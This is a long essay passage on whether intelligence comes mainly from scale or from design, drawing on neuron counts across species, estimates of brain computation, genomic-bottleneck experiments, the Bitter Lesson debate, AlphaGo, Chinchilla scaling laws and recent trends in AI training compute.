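In most groups of mammals, larger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons, so the number of neurons grows more slowly than brain mass. Among whales and hoofed animals, the number of cortical neurons is roughly proportional to brain mass to the power of 0.60, so doubling the mass adds only about 50% more neurons. For primates the exponent is 0.93, so doubling the mass nearly doubles the neurons. These formulas predict that a brain of human mass, 1,460 grams, would have about 2 billion cortical neurons in a hoofed animal and 24.5 billion in a primate.

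The actual human count of 16.3 billion is a third below the primate prediction, although Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues say it is about right for the mass of our cortex. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. This is probably the best biological evidence that scale is important, since our ancestors seem to have become more intelligent without departing from the primate pattern. But the pattern only describes the numbers and masses of cells, so human neurons could fit it even if they were connected quite differently from a monkey's.

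Neuron counts are also less certain than people usually assume. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the figure of 86 billion and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies that put the average number of cortical neurons at 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. In each study, the highest individual count was about twice the lowest. Some of that spread may be measurement error, but if it is real, two adults can differ in their number of cortical neurons by as much as an average person and a gorilla, even though the differences in ability between ordinary adults are far smaller.

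An experiment with guppies comes closer to testing size directly. Researchers bred some of the fish for large brains and others for small ones. The two lines came to differ by more than 15% in relative brain mass, and they performed differently on cognitive tests. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) found that the larger brains had correspondingly more neurons. A few generations of breeding leave little time for a new design to evolve, so the result supports the view that more neurons make a better brain, though the breeding may have changed other things too.

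### Elephants, whales and birds

The elephant rules out the simplest version of the size theory. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person's. Of these, 251 billion were in the cerebellum, perhaps because controlling a trunk is complicated. The elephant's cortex has twice the volume of ours but only 5.6 billion neurons, slightly fewer than a chimpanzee's six or seven billion.

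Counting only cortical neurons, instead of all neurons, gives the elephant a much more plausible rank. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* reports that elephants are worse than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in mirrors, although the review that Shulman and Bostrom cite ranks elephants with the great apes. Counting only cortical neurons is reasonable, but it means accepting that a neuron's contribution depends on the circuit it belongs to.

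Pilot whales could be a problem even for the idea that the number of cortical neurons explains intelligence. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has over 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex. That would be more than in any other mammal studied, and more than twice the usual human estimate. They counted the cells inside small frames on selected slices of tissue and scaled up, a method called stereology.

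Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such counts are far too high. Using the soup method on a minke whale, they found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, while an earlier study using stereology had reported 12.8 billion. They predict only about 3 billion for the closely related short-finned pilot whale, based on the formula for whales and hoofed animals. They attribute the difference to undersampling, because the earlier minke study used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain.

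Undersampling doesn't seem enough to explain the difference. A count of 215 randomly sampled neurons has a random error of about 7%, or somewhat more if density varies, but it isn't biased upward. The older total would also require an average of 11,263 neurons per milligram of grey matter, while the densest block in the new study had 4,510, so even sampling only the densest blocks wouldn't have produced it. One of the methods may be miscounting whale neurons for another reason, such as the antibody missing some of them or the frames favouring dense layers. The new count fits the pattern in related animals, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it comes from half the brain of one minke whale, and researchers still need to count a pilot whale's neurons by the same method.

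Whale neurons may not be equivalent to ours. A minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter, less branched input fibres than a giraffe's, and the whale's neurons contain a protein that suggests they use some of their energy to produce heat.

Crows and parrots are surprisingly intelligent for animals with very small brains, largely because their neurons are small and tightly packed. *Bird brains* describes counts by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, who found about twice as many neurons in songbirds and parrots as in primates with brains of the same size. Birds also keep a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium, the bird equivalent of the cortex, for each neuron in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals.

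Neuron counts explain most, but not all, of how ravens can be so intelligent with such small brains. A raven has a little over a billion neurons in its pallium, about as many as a small monkey has in its cortex and less than a fifth as many as a chimpanzee has. Yet *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens perform about as well as great apes on cognitive tests. The tests may be too easy to show a difference, or shorter connections may let a bird's neurons work faster. If neither explains the result, ravens must be making better use of each neuron, which would be an advantage of design.

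### How much computation a brain does

To compare brains with computers, we also need to know how much computation each neuron does. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and judged it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

The range comes mainly from counting signals. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At the simplest, modelling a signal means adding one number to a total, which takes 1 FLOP. Modelling how its effect rises and fades might take 100. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high ones 10¹⁷. Carlsmith argues that including the brain's other signalling processes would not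 raise the numbers much.

Carlsmith also considered scaling up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina in Moravec's estimate. He gave this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain. Another method sets an upper limit using the brain's energy supply of about 20 watts. At body temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the Landauer minimum, so the brain can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stressed that the science is far from settled and that the experts he consulted may have leaned toward low estimates.

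In 2020, a chip that ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost about $10,000, so $100,000 would have bought enough chips to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, was above the range. Unless the range is much too low, AI researchers in 2020 had fast enough hardware to run a human-level mind but lacked the software. Such a machine would also need enough memory and fast enough connections.

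We can make a similar comparison for training. A person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain has done 10²⁴ FLOP by then, and at the top of Carlsmith's range it has done 10²⁶. Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 is higher, at 5 × 10²⁶, and Grok 4 is not generally considered an AGI. So if the range is about right, people benefit from something besides the amount of computation, which could be the brain's structure, its way of learning or the kind of experience it learns from.

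### Does the cortex repeat one circuit?

The structure might still be simple. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex uses variations of one basic circuit. His idea started in the 1950s, when he pushed an electrode straight down through the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch and found that the neurons along its path mostly responded to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. He inferred that the cortex consists of narrow vertical columns that work in much the same way, and that evolution enlarged it mainly by adding columns. An area would then be visual because it receives signals from the eyes, and its circuit could have learned to process sound if it had received signals from the ears.

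If Mountcastle was right, the cortex uses one design for vision, hearing, movement and language, which makes it a versatile architecture much like the one Moravec wanted. In the best-known experiments testing this idea, researchers routed signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound.

*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery. In a newborn ferret or hamster, researchers destroy part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain region where many nerve fibres from the eye normally end. They also cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which passes visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

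In ferrets, neurons in the rewired auditory cortex developed responses typical of the visual cortex. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex* describes how they came to prefer edges at particular angles and movement in particular directions. In a later experiment, researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still identified lights correctly after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay, but lost this ability when the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

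This is impressive evidence that the auditory cortex can process visual signals and that the animal can use the results. But *Against cortical reorganisation* points out that the ferrets only had to detect a light. Any sensory area might be able to detect a signal, and the experiment didn't test whether the animals could use the new sensitivity to angles. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* also reports that some neurons in the auditory areas respond to visual stimuli even in normal ferrets. Sight and hearing pose similar problems, because both require finding patterns in a stream of signals from a sense organ. The auditory cortex's success with vision is therefore little evidence that the same circuit could learn to plan or to use language.

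Cortical areas also differ in ways that a strict version of Mountcastle's proposal doesn't predict. The layer that receives most input from the thalamus is thick in the primary visual cortex of primates and barely visible in their motor cortex. In monkeys, typical neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, have many times as many connection points as those in the primary visual cortex. These could still be different settings of one design, but the settings may largely determine what each area can compute. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes simulations by Christoph Stöckl and colleagues in which an evolutionary algorithm adjusted only how likely different types of neuron were to connect. That was enough to produce networks with built-in computing abilities, including some control of movement.

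Even a uniform cortex would be only one part of the brain. It contains less than a fifth of our neurons, and the other regions have their own circuits. The hippocampus stores memories of places and events. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature, and so helps determine what the animal wants. A mouse flees from a rapidly expanding shadow largely because of a circuit through the superior colliculus, which works before the cortex has learned anything about hawks. A general learner in the cortex therefore develops alongside specialised systems that direct its attention and reward some outcomes over others.

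### Abilities present at birth

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks these inherited abilities matter more than AI researchers usually assume. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), he argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. For example, spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth.

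His most convincing example comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig very different burrows, some with longer and more complicated tunnels. When mothers of one species raise the young of another, the young still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. They can't have learned this from the mothers who raised them, so they must have inherited it.

In other cases, animals inherit a structure and fill it in by learning. Young rats form a map of their surroundings in the hippocampus the first time they explore an open space. The tendency to form a map is innate, but its content depends on the place. Similarly, monkeys prefer faces to other things the first time they see faces, but they have to learn to recognise individuals.

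Zador gives an evolutionary reason for this. Suppose the newborns of one species perform at 98% of adult ability, while those of another start at 50% and need a month to catch up. All else being equal, the first species will outcompete the second because more of its young survive the month. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better adult performance, or when the environment changes too quickly for evolution to keep up. For example, an animal can inherit a tendency to look for fruit trees, but it has to learn where this year's fruit is.

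The examples are mostly abilities that an animal needs to survive its first weeks. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, which is largely the ability to deal with problems our ancestors never faced. People have to learn algebra and chess openings, and Zador himself calls humans an outlier because we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. An innate structure might still make that learning much faster.

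### What fits in a genome

A simple calculation shows that a genome can specify all the wiring of a small brain but not of a large one. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses. Identifying one neuron takes a little over 8 bits, so listing the target of every synapse would take about 60,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

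The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and, by Zador's cautious estimate, 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying one of 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so listing the target neuron of every synapse would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each one of four and so worth 2 bits, which means it holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, less than a gigabyte. The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, even if the genome encoded nothing else.

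The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. A rule might make each neuron connect to its nearest neighbours, or to any cell with a particular molecule on its surface, and the same rule can wire ten neurons or ten billion.

People who think the brain is a simple general learner see this as strong support for their view. If the genome can't contain the wiring, then most of the detail in an adult brain must come from experience and chance. *Lost in translation* makes the related point that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person. It seems to follow that evolution supplied a compact learning system, and that engineers need only find something similar and make it large enough.

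Zador starts from the same numbers and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He thinks evolution compressed what it had learned over hundreds of millions of years into the rules, a process he calls the genomic bottleneck. Because only general and useful patterns fit through, animals are born with structure that works immediately and helps them learn. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. Our genome could apparently have been larger, so its small size may be an advantage.

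The calculation is consistent with both views, because a short description can produce something highly specialised. The digits of pi look random, but a few lines of code generate them. A spider's genome holds the instructions for building both the spider and its web.

The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, but that is still a lot of room for a design. If just 1% of it affects how the brain develops, that is 60 million bits, about a thousand times as much as a bare program for training a transformer. Most of those bits may have no equivalent in an AI system, because genes also have to describe the chemistry of living cells, which a programmer can ignore. But the rest still leave room for many useful biases that nobody has put into a transformer.

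Zador goes further and argues that only a machine structured like a brain can match human abilities. He wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's language, and that scaling up current methods alone seemed unlikely to change this. Large language models made that judgement look wrong within a few years, even though the transformers they are built on have little in common with the cortex. His doubts have held up better for animals' physical skills, such as building a nest.

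### Experiments with a genomic bottleneck

Zador and his colleagues have since tested whether useful abilities can pass through a bottleneck, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain, and gave every neuron in the large network a binary label. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly they should connect. The researchers built the whole brain by repeating this for every pair. They then trained the brain briefly on a task, trained the genome to reproduce the improved connections, used it to build a new brain, and started again.

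In a test on handwritten digits, a large network with 636,010 adjustable numbers reached 98% accuracy after ordinary training. A genome of 1,973 numbers, 322 times smaller, produced a network that scored 94% before any training. When the researchers shuffled that network's connections, accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing, so the score depended on the specific pattern of connections. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% after full training. On the video game BeamRider, performance stayed close to that of a trained network even when the genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

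These results show that a compact set of rules can encode skill at a particular task. That supports Zador's claim about innate behaviour, though the tasks were quite easy. A classifier with 7,850 weights and no hidden layer can get about 92% of handwritten digits right, so most of the large network's 636,010 weights were unnecessary. The compression was also far less than the factor of 600,000 in the human case.

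There was less evidence that a bottleneck produces better learners. Shuvaev and colleagues had expected the compressed networks to learn faster, but the networks only started from a higher level and then improved at the normal rate. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. Transfer worked better from the colour photographs to pictures of house numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 rounds of training and the uncompressed one after 4.8. The first layers detect simple features such as edges, which are useful for many kinds of picture, while the last layers were too specific to help.

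Compression also discouraged odd solutions. A simulated cheetah that learned without compression often moved by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. With only about fivefold compression, it ran normally and adapted much faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. The researchers suggest that a compact genome has no room for tricks that work in only one situation.

Newer experiments have studied how a brain grows. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks from copies of a single module, much as Mountcastle imagined the cortex. The networks had to remember strings of zeros and ones, and they gained another copy each time the task got harder. For strings of up to 40 digits and modules of 80 neurons, ordinary training has to set more than 240,000 connections between modules. A small genome network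 generated those connections with far fewer adjustable numbers, and it needed hardly any more of them as modules were added. Earlier work had shown that simply copying the connections between modules, as well as the modules themselves, doesn't work, so the repeated circuit still needed a suitable wiring plan.

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown by developmental rules were 8.4 times as likely to be competent at a task as networks with random wiring. The wiring affected performance more than the networks' ability to adapt while running did. However, the sample contained only 65 competent random networks, and the two groups also differed in connection strength. The researchers did not test other compact ways of describing a network, so the advantage might not be specific to biological growth.

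All these experiments used small networks on narrow tasks. They make Zador's idea plausible as an account of how a spider hunts. Nobody has yet shown that a bottleneck helps produce an AI system with broad abilities.

### Humans, chimpanzees and culture

The comparison with chimpanzees is the hardest for both sides to explain. Our brains are about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's and have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons. This is a small difference by the standards of AI, where training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Yet the difference in ability is large enough that people have built spacecraft, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites.

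Supporters of the size theory can argue that intelligence rises sharply beyond some threshold. Zador finds no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks, and modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, which left little time for a major redesign. But a small change in design can have large effects. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. Most of these differences probably do nothing, but the rest could include important changes to how the brain grows or learns.

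Another explanation is culture. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard University, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their achievements less to individual intelligence than to an ability to learn from each other. Each generation keeps what the last one knew and adds a little, so no individual has to be clever enough to invent farming, mathematics or a rocket engine from nothing.

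The historical record fits the idea that human abilities depend on accumulated knowledge as well as brain size. Human brains reached roughly their present size at least 200,000 years ago, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. Brain size can't explain these advances, because it didn't increase during the period. Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior after eating a local fern, probably because they lacked the local knowledge to prepare it properly.

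A 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared children aged about two and a half with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children were hardly better than the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others and understanding what others were trying to do. This suggests that humans have a particular advantage in acquiring culture, though it doesn't rule out a general advantage that appears later in childhood, when the brain has matured further.

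Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees don't become like people when they grow up among us. In the 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee named Gua with their infant son for nine months, and she never learned to speak. Apes can't control their voices as we do, so later researchers taught them signs. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned more than a hundred, but no ape has developed language with anything like a young child's grammar.

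Size and culture may also have reinforced each other. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that the amount of energy apes can get limits how many neurons they have, and that our ancestors overcame this limit. Herculano-Houzel has argued that they did it by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available. People learn to cook from each other, so culture may have provided the energy for the larger brains that made more culture possible.

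The cultural explanation therefore accounts for what people have achieved since human brains stopped getting larger, but not for how they became able to accumulate knowledge. That ability required some change in the brain, which may have been more neurons, a specific adaptation for imitation or language, or both. We can't tell which by comparing humans with chimpanzees, because the two species differ in both brain size and genes.

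## What has more computing power bought in AI so far?

Humans and chimpanzees differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to separate the effects of size from those of design. AI researchers can test the effect of computing power more directly by training the same kind of network with ten times as much and seeing what improves. They also have a seventy-year record of which methods worked best. This evidence bears most directly on the bottleneck claim, that the main limit on progress has been computing power rather than ideas.

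### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known historical case for the claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods which exploit computation work best in the end, by a wide margin. He meant search (trying out many possibilities and comparing them) and learning, both of which can use almost any amount of extra computation.

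Sutton's explanation starts from the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to work as if their computers will never get faster, and the obvious way to improve a program is then to build in what people know about the problem. This works at first and is satisfying to do. But the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge makes the program too complicated to benefit much from a faster machine. Eventually someone overtakes it with search or learning on a bigger computer. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, programs that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

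Sutton argues that researchers should build AI systems with methods for discovering things, rather than with what researchers have already discovered. Somebody still has to invent those methods, so his lesson is compatible with the claim that compute is a bottleneck but much weaker than the claim that compute is enough. He has since criticised the idea that language models are the right method to scale.

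### Go, step by step

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means considering 3.9 billion sequences in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Deep Blue could also judge a chess position fairly well by adding up the value of the pieces and of other features its designers had chosen. Nobody managed to write a comparable formula for Go. For decades, programmers filled Go programs with patterns and rules from experts, but a good amateur could still beat the programs.

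In 2006 researchers began to use Monte Carlo tree search in Go programs. The program judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it and counting the wins, then spends more time on the moves that have done well. This takes a lot of computation but hardly any knowledge of Go, and within a few years it produced strong amateur play.

DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to search in 2016. One network learned to suggest moves, first by imitating human experts in 30 million positions and then by playing against itself. Another learned from self-play to estimate who would win from a position. With both networks guiding the search, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one.

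A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games. It started by playing at random. Before each move it explored 1,600 continuations, which usually led it to a better move than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to guess the better move immediately, which improved the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee.

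The programs became stronger as DeepMind removed human knowledge of Go from them, which is the pattern Sutton describes. But a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. His main example was image labelling. The networks that succeeded at it were convolutional, meaning that people had designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. Making a network learn this would, he wrote, raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture, label the training pictures and design special chips. Where they leave something out, the network can fail badly. Brooks mentions one that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit, a mistake no human would make, because people know that stop signs are red.

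Brooks's point also applies to the Go programs, which he doesn't discuss. AlphaGo Zero's network was convolutional. The program's designers gave it the rules of the game, designed it to treat rotated or reflected boards as equivalent, and ran it on chips that Google had built for neural networks. DeepMind reported that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points to the program's rating, and a player with a 600-point advantage wins about 97% of games.

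Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks have convolution and some invariances built in, but he treats these as a small part of the design, while Brooks thinks they are a large part of what it takes to build these networks. Both can be right, because a few well-chosen assumptions may take little code and still save a great deal of computation.

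Go also allows a rough version of the test proposed at the start, running new methods on old hardware and old methods on new hardware. It suggests that strong play needed both faster computers and new methods. Training the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, took roughly 10²³ FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, ran at about 10¹² FLOP/s and would have needed about 3,000 years. The methods of 1997 would not have done well on the hardware of 2017 either. A computer a thousand times as fast can search only about one move further ahead in Go, or two and a half with the best possible pruning, and those methods included no good way to evaluate the positions it reached.

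### What a scaling law predicts

Go shows that compute was necessary, but not how much improvement each increase buys. For language models, researchers have measured this. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to their errors:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model was certain and right, the loss is 0. If it gave the right token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict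 perfectly what a person will write next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from finite data. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

The constants that Hoffmann's team published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper by reading each dot's position and converting its colour into a loss. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that the best use of compute was about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for its own large model, Chinchilla, based on two other methods. The constants were off because the fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made it stop too early, and because the paper rounded an important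 exponent. Stopping early also made the margins of error so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. They imply about 20 tokens per weight, which agrees with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the practical advice still holds under various changes to the analysis.

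Chinchilla has 70 billion weights (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, 2 for the prediction and 4 for the backward pass, so the total is about 6 × N × D, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The law implies that if we had ten times as much compute, we should multiply both N and D by about √10, or 3.16.

| Compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Loss |
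|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053, or less than 3%, and raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right token from 13.9% to 14.6%. The next tenfold increase adds ten times as much computing power but lowers the loss by only 0.035. The gains look larger if we leave out E, the minimum loss for any model. The rest of the loss falls by about a third with every tenfold increase, and in the formula this continues indefinitely.

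The size of that removable part is uncertain, however. The standard error of E is 0.03, while Chinchilla's removable loss is 0.157. Predictions far beyond the data also depend on the form of the equation. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a new one. The two were about equally accurate at the furthest distance tested when fitted to a full set of training runs, but the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large when fitted to a more limited selection.

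### What lower error leaves open

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss on text like its training text. This is the weak scaling hypothesis, the version that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept as testable. A scaling law can't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of difficult reasoning, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. A model learns to reason, and the probability it gives to the right token in these cases rises from 10% to 90%. This is a huge change for users, but the loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, so the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0022, a small fraction of the drop from a tenfold increase in compute. The average could fall by as much if the model became slightly better at guessing names and punctuation. Loss can therefore fall smoothly whether an important ability improves suddenly or not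 at all.

The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of text of the same quality. At 20 tokens per weight, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP should use about 40 trillion tokens, and a run with a hundred times as much compute should use about 400 trillion. If developers have to repeat text or use worse text, the formula no longer applies in this form.

### How fast compute has grown

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the compute used to train leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Falling prices, to which Sutton attributed the growth of computation, explain only part of this increase. Companies have also bought far more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs.

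Brooks warned in 2019 that Moore's law was slowing and that heavy use of computation would become impractical. So far, companies have compensated by spending more. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

Some of these sources of growth will run out. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and if the trend continues, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of the largest training runs. The leading companies can outpace the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, since Epoch estimates that most of the world's AI compute still belongs to others. After that, keeping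 up the same growth would require the whole industry to expand faster, when it is already spending close to a trillion dollars a year.

### Measured ability and training compute

To see the effect of this growth, we need a measure of ability that covers several years. Most tests are useful only for a short time, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, using the values that best reproduce the known scores. The calculation uses no information about compute or release dates, so any rise in the index with compute is not built into the method. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.

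Meta's Llama models show the effect of training compute alone most clearly, because Meta released several sizes at the same time and trained them by much the same methods. In Epoch AI's table, the smallest of the first Llama models scores 96 and the largest, with about 14 times the compute, scores 110. Among the Llama 3.1 models of 2024, scores rise from 115 to 129 with a 50-fold increase in compute. These gains work out to roughly 8 to 12 points for each tenfold increase, although the older models' scores have margins of error of up to 9 points in either direction.

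At that rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would add about 6 to 8 points a year. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so training compute would explain about half of the progress even if the best models had kept up with that growth.

Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scores 21 points more than GPT-4 on the index. If the Llama models are a fair guide, a threefold increase in compute would account for at most 6 of these points. The rest must have come from better methods, better data or more computation during use. Epoch also found that progress on the index sped up around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but the growth of training compute did not speed up.

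The index is limited to what benchmarks test. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the index.

### Computing while answering

The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers train it to do this by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

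A transformer needs about 2 FLOP per active weight to produce a token. With 100 billion active weights, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. An answer preceded by 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is what a human brain does in ten seconds by Carlsmith's middle estimate. The theory described earlier explains why the extra reasoning should help, since each additional token allows another sequential step of computation.

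Two pairs of models suggest how much reasoning before answering helps. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model behind its V3. By the company's account, this cost about a twentieth as much as the original training. V3 scores 133 on the index and R1 scores 140. In July 2025 Alibaba, another Chinese company, released two versions of a Qwen3 model of the same size. The one that reasons before answering scored 145 and the other scored 139. These gains of six or seven points are about what the Llama models got from a four- to sevenfold increase in training compute. But both reasoning models had further training and also gave longer answers, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

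Additional thinking time seems to improve results less and less. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that spend more computation on each answer. Across four generations, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the Pro versions scored between 0.3 and 3 points higher than the standard versions, which is within the margins of error.

### GPT-5

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, released six months apart in 2025, are a good test of the view that training compute determines ability. GPT-4.5, the larger effort, used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used the Llama 3 models to estimate how much this should have improved GPT-4.5, and found that it did at least as well as the trend predicted, so scaling had not stopped working.

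According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its immediate predecessor. It still scored higher on the index, with 150 against 138 for GPT-4.5. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this pattern.

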